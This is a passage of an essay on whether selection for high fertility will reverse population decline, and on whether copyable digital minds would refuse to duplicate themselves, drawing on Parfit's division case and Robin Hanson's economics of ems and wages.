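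Assume for now that no daughter of a low-fertility woman ever switches. Each high-fertility woman then has *F* daughters, of whom *pF* follow her example, so a group that begins with *N* women has *pF* × *N* in the next generation and (*pF*)^*t* × *N* after *t* generations. It grows only if

*p* × *F* > 1

Low-fertility women have too few daughters to replace themselves. If *pF* is less than 1, the high-fertility group also shrinks and loses fewer and fewer daughters to the low-fertility group, so the whole population declines. This can happen even when high-fertility women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves and daughters usually take after their mothers.

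In the example that Arenberg and colleagues give, daughters can switch both ways. High-fertility women average 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women 0.33. A high-fertility woman's daughter has an 80 percent chance of following her mother, and a low-fertility woman's daughter has a 75 percent chance. The numbers in the next generation, *H*′ and *L*′, follow from the current numbers, *H* and *L*:

*H*′ = (0.8 × 1.2)*H* + (0.25 × 0.33)*L* = 0.96*H* + 0.0825*L*

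*L*′ = (0.2 × 1.2)*H* + (0.75 × 0.33)*L* = 0.24*H* + 0.2475*L*

The population soon settles at about 755 high-fertility women in every thousand, whatever the starting mix. These 755 have 906 daughters, of whom 725 also have high fertility. The 245 low-fertility women have 81 daughters, of whom 20 switch to high fertility. The next generation therefore has 745 high-fertility women and 242 low-fertility women, 987 in all. The population shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation, even though the high-fertility women, who make up three-quarters of it, have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

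The example is close to the line between growth and decline. Because some daughters switch from low to high fertility, *pF* only has to exceed about 0.975, instead of 1, for the population to grow. If retention were 82 percent instead of 80, *pF* would be 0.984 and the population would grow by about 0.7 percent per generation. The example therefore refutes the claim that humanity must grow simply because high fertility runs in families, but it does not establish that humanity will shrink.

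In a survey of this shrinking population, women from large families would have more children than average. Arenberg and colleagues think other researchers have mistakenly taken such a correlation as proof of future growth.

The Amish are far above this line. With 6.1 children per woman and a replacement level of 2.1, *F* is about 2.9, and at 85 percent retention, *pF* is nearly 2.5. If a generation takes 28 years, the population should double every 21 or 22 years, close to the rate that Elizabethtown College has recorded since 2017.

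### Falling birth rates in the most fertile populations

The Amish are a tiny fraction of the world's high-fertility population, most of which lives in poorer countries. Arenberg and colleagues looked at surveys from 48 mainly developing countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births each year. They compared how many children women had by age 30, from women born in the early 1950s to those born in the late 1980s. The number fell in 46 of the 48. Women having children later could explain part of this decline, but it also appears when children are counted at older ages.

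Fertility fell in all 16 groups of Indian women defined by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Eight of those groups were Muslim, so the result is some evidence against a forecast that high Muslim fertility will persist.

Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20 percent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, whether or not they attended services. Retention has also been poor, since the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

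The argument for an inevitable rebound requires at least one large-family group to stay above replacement permanently, but fertility is falling in most of today's high-fertility populations. This decline does not prove that every group will end up below replacement, because fertility that has fallen from five children per woman to three could still level off at two and a half.

### How much selection has raised fertility so far

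Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured the effect of selection on fertility using data from 40 developing countries. Large families contribute more daughters to the next generation than small ones do. If those daughters also have more children themselves, they raise average fertility. Vogl compared actual fertility with what it would have been if large and small families had contributed the same number of women.

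In Bolivia, the extra weight lowered fertility by 2 to 3 percent among women born between 1945 and 1954, but raised it by 6 to 9 percent among those born between 1975 and 1983. The reversal has to do with education. Before the decline, better-educated parents had more children than others. Their daughters also received more schooling and were among the first to have small families, even though they came from the largest ones. Once educated women in both generations were having fewer children, daughters from large families again tended to have large families themselves.

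Across all 40 countries, the effect was close to zero while fertility was above about four children per woman. It averaged 4 percent once fertility fell below three, which is a tenth of a child at a fertility rate of 2.5. Vogl describes the effect as small but systematic. By comparison, the equation Collins and Page used adds three-tenths of a child per generation.

The effect of selection may grow relative to other influences on fertility. Vogl's data come from countries that were still in the middle of their demographic transition, and the tendency for people from large families to have large families themselves grew stronger as fertility fell. Even a tenth of a child per generation would add up to one child after ten generations if nothing offset it. So far, though, other influences have lowered fertility by several children in two or three generations, far more than selection has added.

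Rich countries are further along in the decline, and their fertility has not recovered either. Geruso and Spears, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, distinguish the birth rate in a given year from the average number of children that women born in the same period have over their lives. The yearly rate can jump when women have children sooner, for instance because a government offers a bonus, even if they do not have more children in total. Changes in timing do not affect the lifetime average, which has not rebounded anywhere it has fallen to a low level.

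This is good evidence against a quick recovery, but weaker evidence about the long run. Low fertility has lasted only a generation or two in most countries, so an upward push of 0.1 to 0.3 children per generation would be hard to detect during a continuing cultural decline. A co-author of the 2019 projection made a similar point in a comment at Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog. He granted that culture may push fertility down, but said that anyone who explains permanent decline by culture has to show how culture can keep offsetting a force that accumulates over time.

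### Hanson's view of future human fertility

Hanson has long expected selection to reverse the fertility decline eventually. In the blog post *Future Fertility*, he argued that groups such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons were already growing as a share of the population. He thought that over a thousand to a million years, as long as enough people could choose their own fertility, a substantial part of the population would inherit a tendency to double at least every century. If the economy could not keep doubling that fast, income per person would fall towards subsistence. He added that the same reasoning would apply to descendants designed in computer files instead of DNA.

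He has become more doubtful that selection will reverse the decline soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he weighed the papers on both sides and found it suspicious that a reversal should come now, when selection had not produced one in ancient Greece and Rome or in the past few centuries. The Roman comparison may be weak evidence for his doubt. A commenter replied that, according to recent scholarship, the empire's population was roughly stationary and only its elite deliberately limited family size.

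Hanson's current view, in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, is that the economy will most likely decline for several centuries, beginning in about forty years, until groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews make the population grow again. He allows that human-level AI or much longer lives could prevent this.

*Bow To Our Future Overlords* argues that the most important feature of religious groups with large families is their insularity. Any group can have large families for a while, but few can keep having them while their members follow the same media as everyone else and work alongside them. National cultures once differed greatly, but even they were not separate enough to prevent fertility from falling almost everywhere.

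Hanson's own examples show how hard it is to predict which groups will keep growing. Hutterite fertility has fallen far since 1950. He once listed the Mormons among the groups gaining ground, but in the later post he uses them as a warning that a group can assimilate and adopt the world's birth rates.

A commenter on that post also argued that the Amish may not be able to stay isolated if they keep growing. Three hundred million Amish could not all live in small farming communities. They would either run short of land and have fewer children, or move to cities and meet the culture they had avoided. At their growth rate since 2017, the Amish would reach 300 million in a little over two centuries, so they would have to solve this problem well before they could replace the rest of the country.

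Hanson claimed in the same post that the main change of the past half century was in how many women become mothers, not in how many children each mother has. But Geruso and Spears find that childlessness explains only 38 percent of the fall in lifetime births in the advanced economies they studied, and that in many populations even mothers average too few children to replace the population. A recovery would therefore need larger families as well as more mothers.

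### Retention and the fertility of the most fertile group

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how many children of large families will have large families themselves, and about how many children the most fertile groups will have in a century or two. Under the retention condition, a group that loses more of its children needs a higher birth rate to hold its numbers. With replacement at 2.1 births per woman and no converts, that rate is 2.1 divided by the fraction of children who stay.

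| Retention | Children per woman needed to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.2 |
| 85% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.2 |
| 35% | 6.0 |

At their present fertility of about six, the Amish could see almost two-thirds of their children leave the community and still not shrink. At their present retention, they could have fewer than half as many children as they do now and still not shrink. Their growth would stop only after a large fall in fertility or retention, or a moderate fall in both. If retention fell to 70 percent and fertility to three, for example, their population would only just hold steady.

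Changes that large have happened before. Hutterite fertility roughly halved within a few decades, and many countries have gone from six children per woman to fewer than three in two generations. But the share of Amish children who stay in the community has risen over the past century, even as the surrounding society grew richer and less like theirs. This is the best evidence that a strict group can keep its members in a modern economy, although it comes from a population smaller than many cities.

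A single group that kept its large families and retained its children would be enough to reverse the decline. Geruso and Spears, as summarized in *Perpetually Declining Population?* (jefftk, 2023), project that annual births will fall below 10 million within 300 to 600 years. If the Amish kept up their recent growth for 300 years, there would be about 4.7 billion of them. Nobody should expect that to happen, but it shows how much a projection of steady decline depends on every such group eventually having smaller families or seeing its children leave.

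Religious groups with large families may not take over the human population, because too many of their children could leave or their birth rates could fall. Human parents have to win over each new generation of children, who can see how everyone else lives, whereas a copy starts out with its original's preferences.

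## Reasons a mind might refuse to duplicate itself

Copies would inherit any reluctance to make more copies, so the attitudes of the first copyable minds could last a long time. The first uploads might well be reluctant, since they would remember human lives in which nobody had a double. But a demographic transition requires copying to fall as minds grow richer, so either the reasons against copying would have to grow stronger with wealth or the reasons for it would have to weaken.

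### Parfit's division case

A mind might refuse to duplicate itself because it is unsure whether the copy would be itself or somebody else. The British philosopher Derek Parfit examined this doubt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an imagined operation he credited to his fellow philosopher David Wiggins.

Parfit builds up to the operation in stages. Surgeons first move a man's whole brain into the body of his identical twin, whose own brain is beyond repair. The man who wakes up has the first man's memories and character, and most people would agree on reflection that he is the same man in a new body. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled half of the brain, so the man should also survive if the surgeons transplant one half of his brain and destroy the other. Parfit assumes that either half could do the work of both. In the final version, the man is one of three triplets,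 and the surgeons put one half of his brain into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and each believes he is the original and seems to remember his life.

Parfit rejects four accounts of what has happened to the man. The first is that he died, but either half of his brain would have been enough to save him, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The second and third are that he survived as one of the two people or as the other, but there is no reason to pick one over the other. The fourth is that he survived as both, but the two could live at opposite ends of the Earth, forget each other and one day play tennis as strangers.

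The objection to surviving as both successors depends on the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time, which Weaver and Turri call the one-person-one-place rule in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*. But in experiments about imagined accidents that split a person in two, many participants identified the original with both successors at once.

Parfit's own solution is that there is nothing further to find out. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could know everything that happened without deciding whether the old party still existed. In the same way, anyone who knows that there will be two people, each with half the man's brain and all of his psychology, knows the whole outcome. Parfit thinks the best description is that neither of them is the original man, but that this hardly matters. What matters is relation R, the links of memory, intention and character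 that connect a person to a later one, with the right kind of cause. Personal identity (PI) is this relation plus uniqueness (U), the condition that only one later person has it:

PI = R + U

A second successor removes uniqueness (U) but leaves the man's relation to the first successor unchanged. Parfit argues that if this relation would have been enough for survival had there been only one successor, it must still contain nearly everything worth having. He compares someone who dreads division to someone who learns of a drug that would double his years of life and thinks that taking it would kill him. The only difference is that after division the extra years are lived at the same time.

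The American philosopher David Lewis disagreed, holding that what matters "is literally identity", a phrase Parfit quotes. But Lewis also held that two people had shared the man's body even before the operation, so his theory gives no more reason to fear it. People who believe that each person has an indivisible soul or self have the most cause to worry. That soul or self might go to one successor or to neither, and Parfit notes that nobody could ever discover which.

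The scan that creates an upload would probably destroy the brain, but copying the upload later leaves the original running on its own hardware. Doubts about identity are therefore a stronger reason to refuse the first scan than to refuse later copies. An upload might still worry about finding itself in the copy's position. In an example of Hanson's, the original keeps its spouse, its job and a treasured painting, while the copy starts from scratch. Both would remember agreeing to these terms, but the copy would have lost nearly everything it cared about.

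Doubts about identity can also make a mind careless about copying itself, because it has no selfish reason to protect a copy it regards as someone else. In a comment on *Superintelligence 18*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that egoists who do not identify with their copies would consent to copying with almost no assurances about what happened next.

### Rivals, stolen copies and the wish to be unique

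Parfit accepted that dividing into two people might be somewhat worse than ordinary survival. If a man most wanted to write a certain book, both of his successors would want to write it, and it would be pointless for both to do so. The woman he loved might love them both, but she could not give each her undivided attention. Hanson's rule that the original keeps everything settles who owns what, but the copy still loves the same spouse and wants the same job.

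Copying could remove some of these conflicts. Hanson suggested that people who work well together might copy themselves as a team, and a couple could presumably do the same. A home in virtual reality can also be duplicated along with its owner, but a seat on a board or a place in history cannot.

A copy also competes with the original for work. Hanson listed this among the drawbacks an upload would consider, but it gives any single mind little reason to refuse. In a trade with a thousand equally skilled workers, each bears only about a thousandth of the total wage loss that one more copy causes, and refusing does little to protect wages if even a few others keep copying themselves.

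Some minds might refuse for the copy's sake. Hanson assumed that an upload would agree to be copied only if it thought the copy would find its life worth living. In the reading group's discussion, he argued that a low wage is very different from slavery, and that even poor uploads could live without pain, hunger or sickness in surroundings we would find luxurious. Another commenter replied that, under competition, uploads would keep such comforts only if the comforts did not distract them from work. A copy would also have reason to be unhappy if it remembered its original's leisure and had none of its own.

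A mind might also refuse to duplicate itself because a copy could be stolen. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up enslaved in hidden places. He therefore expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid, and perhaps to prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct. The risk grows with the number of copies. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one out of a hundred is nearly 10 percent.

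People may also dislike having a double. Dolan (2021), in *Psychologists have uncovered a new uncanny phenomenon called the “clone devaluation effect”*, reports evidence that duplicated human faces tend to arouse negative emotions. According to Neuroscience News' *Unease Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, the researchers attribute this to our expectation that each face belongs to one person. Uploads could avoid that problem by changing their faces. A wish for a unique character would be harder to satisfy, but it might lead copies to become more different from each other instead of stopping them from copying. Hanson expected an upload in a family of a million to try "all the harder to be different somehow," including in its values.

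### Company, help and shared aims

Hanson assumed that most uploads would value their copies' company, but they might value their copies' help even more. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes people who copy themselves to study a question in depth and report back, or to try meditation for several years. The original then takes up meditation only if the copy liked the results. A copy might cooperate because it shares the original's goal, because the original pays it, or because it regards the two of them as the same person. An original could estimate how likely a copy is to cooperate by considering what it would do in the copy's place.

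Backups would already protect a mind against loss, but a running copy could also protect its projects by carrying on the work at once if something happened to the original.

Shared aims may be the strongest motive for duplicating. Parfit imagined wanting to be both a novelist and a philosopher. After division, each successor could take up one career and be glad of the other's success, much as parents take pride in their children. They would not need to negotiate, because both would inherit the plan he had made beforehand. He foresaw trouble only when one role was unpleasant, since the successor left with it would want to escape it as much as the other did.

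Whether a mind has reason to refuse duplication depends on what it wants. A researcher who wants to be the person who cures a disease would have a rival in a copy, while one who only wants the disease cured would have a helper. For the second researcher, further copies might never stop being useful, in which case greater wealth would lead to more copying.

### What surveys have asked

Researchers do not appear to have surveyed people on whether they would start a copy of themselves and go on living alongside it. The closest survey questions are about uploading, avatars and genetic clones.

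Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, showed 128 online participants clips about two uploaded characters, taken from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Afterwards, 38 percent were willing to upload if their bodies were dying. Most wanted to remain an original, but 28 percent would accept surviving as a copy. When participants ranked their worst worries about uploading, mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points, while being "just a copy or clone" tied for third with hacking at 66. This suggests that safeguards against abuse might persuade more people to upload than philosophical arguments about copies would. But the sample was small, the study had no control group, and the clips may have influenced the answers.

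In *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*, Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026) found similar divisions in a larger survey, which asked 1,001 residents of Dubai what they would want in an ideal future society. Transferring consciousness to an avatar to achieve immortality was the least popular of sixteen options, with 34.9 percent in favour and 35.2 percent against. More respondents, 44.7 percent, favoured controlling several avatars at once, but that would give one mind several bodies without creating a second mind that might want the same spouse or job.

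Few Americans say they would clone themselves. In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a poll of 1,005 American adults, 7 percent said they would do so given the chance. In Time/CNN's *America* (2001), 5 percent said they would and 93 percent said they would not. But a genetic clone begins as a baby, and only 10 percent of those polled in 2001 thought that a dead person's clone would have the same personality. These polls are therefore weak evidence of how people would feel about copies that share their memories and can start work the same day.

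*AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*, an article in The Conversation, reports a study that presented 20 people with eight scenarios about AI replicas of themselves. Participants feared that others would misuse the replicas, and that the replicas would displace them or threaten their individuality. Twenty people are too few to show how common these fears are, but Hanson and Parfit described the same ones.

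### Whether reluctance would grow with wealth

Most of these reasons have no obvious connection to income. A rich mind has no more reason than a poor one to doubt that its copy is itself, and religious objections to duplication apply at any income. Fear of competition should weaken with wealth, because a mind that lives on its investments does not need wages. A rich mind is more attractive to thieves but can afford better security.

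Concern for the copy's life is likely to grow as minds get richer. A mind used to comfort may think a life at subsistence is not worth starting, especially for a copy that would remember the comfort. Rich and powerful minds also tend to hold more things they could not share with a copy, such as high office.

Even a dislike that never changes could produce restraint among the rich if minds copied themselves mainly for money. Suppose that a copy pays its original one unit of income a year. Let the original's satisfaction be the natural logarithm of its income *w*, so that an extra unit matters less to a rich mind, and let its dislike of having a double cost it 0.05 on the same scale. It will make the copy only if

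ln(*w* + 1) − ln *w* > 0.05

At an income of 10, the extra unit is worth about 0.095, so the mind makes the copy. At an income of 100, it is worth only 0.01, so the mind refuses. The mind's decision changes at an income of about 19.5. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches a demographic transition, and it doesn't depend on a custom of giving copies a rich endowment.

The result depends on the terms of payment. If a copy pays its original a tenth of the original's income instead of a fixed sum, the payment is worth 0.095 in log utility at every income, and rich minds copy as readily as poor ones. If minds instead pay for copies because they enjoy the company, rich minds copy more readily, since the same expense lowers their utility less.

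Restraint among rich originals would not stop the population from growing unless their copies became rich too. Under Hanson's terms, a new copy starts out poor even if its original is rich. A copy with an income of 10 would accept an offer that its original, with an income of 100, would turn down.

### Copies made for a single task

Many of these objections are weaker when a copy exists for only an afternoon. It has no time to miss its spouse or look for its own job, and it hardly threatens the original's uniqueness. Brief copies could still lower wages, since a thousand of them do as much work as a few permanent ones, and a thief could steal one as easily as any other copy. The main new objection is that somebody has to end the copy. The notes in *Superintelligence 18* summarize Bostrom's view that it would often be convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, which is in a sense killing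 a person.

Hanson thought many people would refuse to risk such an ending, but others would consider it little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. The copy would lose only its experiences since it was made, and the original would carry on with everything else. He expected selection to favour minds that took the second view.

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagined a gentler way to divide a mind for one task. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last problem. He disconnects the halves of his brain, works on one calculation with each, then reconnects them and writes up the better answer. Afterwards he remembers doing both calculations. Nothing is lost, so few people would have grounds to object. Hanson's task copies would hand over their work but not their memories, so someone could accept Parfit's arrangement and still refuse Hanson's.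 Hanson mentioned merging copies only as something that might become possible later, with a better understanding of the brain.

A mind may also agree in the morning to make a temporary copy, when it does not expect to be the one that ends, and feel differently in the evening when it is. Karnofsky suggests letting the copy retire to a pleasant virtual life, run very slowly and with little computing power. He thinks this could make some digital people comfortable with making temporary copies.

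Retirement, however, turns a temporary copy into a lasting one. Suppose a mind makes one task copy a day and retires each at a thousandth of normal speed, for a thousandth of the normal running cost. After a year, its 365 retired copies together cost a little over a third as much to run as the mind itself, and in less than three years they cost as much. Minds that could not bear to delete their copies would therefore add far more to the population than minds that could. Task copying might also weaken the reluctance to make permanent copies. Karnofsky expects people to try hundreds of approaches to a problem, keep the most successful copy and then duplicate it many times.

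### Hanson's critics and the plasticity of values

Steven Poole, reviewing *The Age of Em* in *The Guardian*, wrote that he would take a plan to upload his mind and destroy his body as "a threat of murder" (quoted in Hanson's *How Culturally Plastic?*). Poole reasoned that the first ems would have minds just like ours and might react the same way, in which case much of Hanson's imagined society would never come about. Hanson also supposed that the em economy would need to scan some human children for their flexible minds, but another reviewer, Peter McCluskey, doubted that regulators would allow it. Ems might greatly outnumber humans and still have little influence over human laws, just as farmers came to outnumber foragers without meddling much in their politics.

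Hanson replied that values have changed this much before. Farming brought marriage, property, war and inequality, all of which violated the values of foragers. A farmer from a thousand years ago might have been just as shocked by industrial society, where people spend fifteen years of their youth in school and then work in large organizations with many explicit rules. People took tens of thousands of years to adapt to farming but only a few centuries to adapt to industry. A typical em would experience thousands of years during the em era, which Hanson thought was plenty of time to adapt. He was less sure that humans would adapt, since they might live through only a few years of that era, but he expected enough of them to volunteer for scanning unless governments everywhere prevented it.

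This is a good answer to anyone who thinks present feelings of horror settle the matter, but history does not show that values always change in favour of reproduction. People in industrial societies also came to accept birth control and small families, which many earlier farmers would have found as strange as factory work. Hanson's case is stronger where copying is profitable, because he argues that cultures adapt to whatever their economy rewards.

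Hanson's examples also combine changes of mind with population replacement. Some foragers may have come to accept farming, but farmers could equally have replaced foragers who never did. Copies begin with adult convictions instead of growing up in a changed world, so a society of copyable minds might change its values more slowly than ours over the same number of years lived. Hanson wrote in 1994 that once the most willing copiers had become dominant, values could change only as fast as minds drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances. A mind that considers copying murder might still do so after a thousand years, even if nearly everyone around it descended from minds that never objected to copying.

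## Robin Hanson's contract lawyer: wages set by the most willing copier

Even if most copyable minds were reluctant to copy themselves, this might do little to keep wages up or numbers down. Hanson argued in 1994 that wages in a trade would fall to roughly the lowest income that any capable upload would accept for its copies. Other uploads would then have to work for that wage or leave the trade. The argument doesn't require uploads to want copies the way some people want children, and the upload in Hanson's example has no wish for copies.

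### How one upload could fill a trade

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is neutral about whether more minds like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start from scratch on the terms described earlier. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. Hanson treats this as a question of income, so the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

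If contract lawyers earn well above the original's minimum, she needs no wealth of her own to make a copy. The copy can begin life in debt, repay the cost of its computer from its wages, and still have enough left to be glad it exists. Hanson adds in a footnote that the original or anyone else might supply the money, and that the deal might be more like a joint investment than a simple loan, with the lender sharing the risk.

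Hanson then drops the assumption that she is neutral. She may enjoy her copies' company and dislike competing with them for work. These feelings raise or lower the income at which she will agree to be copied, but some income is still high enough.

One extra lawyer barely changes the market, so if the first copy was worth making, the second probably is too. The copies reason the same way as the original, and the lowest wage they would accept is the same as hers. Each new lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches that minimum. Hanson grants that some uploads, "perhaps even most", would reject this reasoning. But an upload that refuses to copy itself cannot stop its clients from hiring someone cheaper. There would be more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one upload, and many of the earlier lawyers would have lost their work.

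### A trade worth 100,000 a year

Suppose clients spend 100,000 a year on contract lawyers whatever the wage, so the wage is 100,000 divided by the number of lawyers. Each lawyer needs a computer that costs 50 and never wears out, which at 10 percent interest comes to 5 a year. Most uploads will make a copy only if it can expect to earn 60 a year above its hardware cost, so they stop copying when the wage falls to 65. Then one upload that requires only 10 above that cost starts working as a contract lawyer, and its copies keep copying until the wage falls to 15.

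| | Before the willing upload enters | After its copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 65 | 15 |
| Number of lawyers | about 1,540 | about 6,670 |
| Left after hardware, per lawyer | 60 | 10 |
| Left after hardware, all lawyers together | about 92,300 | about 66,700 |

There are more than four times as many lawyers as before, but as a group they have less to live on because more of the clients' money is spent on computers. The clients get more than four times as much legal work for the same price.

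Wages might give little warning of this, so high wages would be poor evidence that restraint was working. Suppose the willing upload and its copies double in number every month, and the other lawyers leave as soon as the wage falls below 65. After ten months there are 1,024 copies, but the wage is still 65 because every new copy has taken the place of a lawyer who left. After eleven months there are 2,048 copies, all the other lawyers have left, and the wage is 49. A month later it is 24, and it reaches 15 before the end of the thirteenth month.

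The restrained lawyers might not leave so readily, since an upload that would not start a copy on an income of 40 might still take a job at 40 to avoid losing its computer. The wage would then start falling sooner, and more of the 6,670 lawyers would be ones who were already working, but the wage would still end at 15. It would also end at 15 if clients never wanted more than 1,540 lawyers, because demand affects the number of lawyers but not the final wage, which depends only on hardware costs and on what the willing upload will accept.

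### Values limits and subsistence limits

Hanson described two points at which the upload population might stop growing. It reaches a values limit when almost no capable and versatile upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. It reaches a subsistence limit when uploads could not live on lower wages and still do their work. In the example, 65 is a values limit, and so is 15, provided that a lawyer could still do the job with less than 10 left after hardware.

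The closest thing to a demographic transition in Hanson's argument is a values limit, where the population levels off above subsistence because minds would rather not make copies that have to live on less. Hanson accepted that today's typical values would stop growth this way, since few people who would be productive as uploads would be willing to work at subsistence. But he expected that as wages fell, selection would make the values of the few most willing uploads typical.

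Investors could bring this about faster than selection alone. At a wage of 30, an upload that needs 10 beyond its hardware costs can pay a lender another 15 a year, while an upload that needs 60 would not agree to be copied. Hanson therefore expected lenders to look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay. Lenders might also try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved state until something worked. Hanson did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary.

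A footnote to the 1994 essay makes the outcome less bleak than the example suggests. Uploads compete to lower wages per product, not per hour. An upload that does five times as much work as the average lawyer, and insists on the usual 60 above hardware cost, charges 13 for each ordinary lawyer's worth of work. It would undercut the upload that lives on 10 above that cost. If lenders found very talented uploads more easily than extremely frugal ones, the winning family might live quite well, at least until an equally talented upload offered to live on less.

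### "Enough ems" in the 2016 book

By 2016 Hanson was putting more weight on talent and less on extreme values. In a passage from *The Age of Em* reproduced at Econlib, he explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other. He refers readers to a section called "Enough Ems", which is listed as "Enough Entrants" in the 2018 revised edition.

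In his chapter summary for *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs as ems, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. These combinations could give up to a million kinds of worker. With hardware at 5 a year, the wage in the example would be no more than about 20.

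In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from when he was still writing the book, Hanson broke an em's wage into three parts:

wage = *h* + *T*/*N* + *x*

Here *h* is the cost of running an em's hardware, *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *N* is the number of copies that share the training, and *x* is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs 10,000 and 5,000 copies share it, each copy has to earn back only 2. Skill then earns almost no premium, because the best lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else. In the Econlib passage, Hanson points out that if employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, an em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

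Ems' willingness affects only *x*. io9 also reports Hanson's prediction that some ems would offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task. Two good lawyers who did this would reduce *x* to zero for the whole trade.

A mind's willingness to end also affects the wage. An em that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen hours, which helps explain why temporary copies do most of the work in Hanson's book. An em that insisted on time off after work would have to compete with them, even if it would otherwise live on very little.

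In a comment in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson asked whether someone would create copies knowing that they would earn low wages. If a large share of people would, he thought, finding them would take little selection. Employers would then not have to sacrifice talent to find willing people. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, predicted that profit-seeking firms would look for the smartest, most conscientious and most adaptable workers, and that a few hundred people out of seven billion might supply most of the em population. Firms could choose from 70 million people if one in a hundred were willing, but if only one in ten million were, they would have about 700 candidates and might have to take most of them regardless of talent.

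It is less clear how poor ems would be. In his review of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey asks whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied below the review with a guess that 10 percent is typical. If subsistence means the cost of hardware, a lawyer in the example would earn 5.5 and have 0.5 left to live on, while a wage at the top of the book's range would leave 15. Both wages are much closer to the cost of hardware than to 65, but the higher one would leave a lawyer thirty times as much to live on.

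### The same logic for a whole economy

In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy instead of one trade. In the model, investors can buy an ordinary computer or pay for a machine mind that does human work. They put money into whichever pays more until the returns are equal, so a mind's wage settles at the cost of owning the computer it runs on:

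wage = (*r* + *s*) × *P*

*P* is the price of the computer, *r* is the interest rate, and *s* is the yearly rate at which computers get cheaper. The wage has to cover the interest the investor could have earned elsewhere, plus the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. If *r* and *s* hold steady, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices. Hanson assumed that these prices halve every two years, so wages do too.

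With cautious settings, the economy's annual growth rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If a few jobs remain that only humans can do, it doubles every 27 months. With the main settings, the number of machine minds more than doubles every year, so each has less and less to live on even as total output grows rapidly.

The model assumes that the machine population grows as fast as the demand for its labour, and Hanson notes that he did not model variation in fertility. It therefore shows what would follow if enough minds were willing to copy themselves, or if others could copy them without asking, but it is not evidence that minds would be willing. The growth rate is the same whether investors get their money back through debts the minds repay or by owning the minds.

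### Workers who are not interchangeable

For the willing lawyer's copies to bring down everyone's wages, clients must accept them in place of other lawyers, though the copies need not be equally good. In the example, the willing upload can work for 15 and the others want 65, so it undercuts them if it does more than about 23 percent as much work (15/65). A restrained lawyer is safe from being undercut only if it is more than four times as productive as the willing one, or if clients want something the willing one cannot supply.

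Hanson mentioned several things that might protect the other lawyers. A large family of near-identical minds might do badly in creative trades, though in contract law he thought standard workers might have an advantage, because clients would know from the family's reputation what they were getting. In a comment below one of Caplan's posts, he also noted that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. A lawyer who has worked with a client for twenty years can charge more than a newcomer.

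Another family could overcome some of these advantages. If the higher fee would repay the cost of learning the client's business, a lender could pay for one em to learn it and then for many copies of that em. A commenter at Overcoming Bias went further, arguing that if any em earned more than its computing costs, a similar em, perhaps its own copy, would offer to work for one cent less.

The commenter's argument works for routine jobs, but less well for a lawyer whom a client personally trusts. Only copies of that lawyer would know the client equally well, so the wage depends on whether the lawyer and its copies are willing to compete with one another. If they held back, they could stay rich for as long as the client stayed loyal. Such minds might be fairly common, but more minds would work in jobs that suit thousands of identical workers.

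### Lenders who want their money back

A copy that owes money might refuse to pay. The lender could repossess the computer, but that would shut down the only worker who could repay the debt. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse credit to any upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or might lend to the family as a whole. He added that the law would have to allow such arrangements. Legislators who would never hold one sibling liable for another's debts might well refuse to allow them.

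Copying could continue without lenders, but more slowly. At a wage of 65, a willing lawyer that owns its computer and lives on 10 can save 55 a year, enough to buy a computer for a copy every eleven months. At a wage near 15, it can save only about 5 a year, so buying a computer takes about ten years. So weak enforcement would do little to stop the willing family from taking over the trade, but it could keep wages above the minimum for a long time.

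It would be a bigger obstacle for the lawyer Hanson began with. An upload that is neutral about having copies would pay for one only as an investment, so it too would need a way to get its money back. It might trust its copy more than a bank would, but a mind that would cheat its lenders after being copied has good reason to expect its copy to cheat it as well.

### How many willing minds it takes

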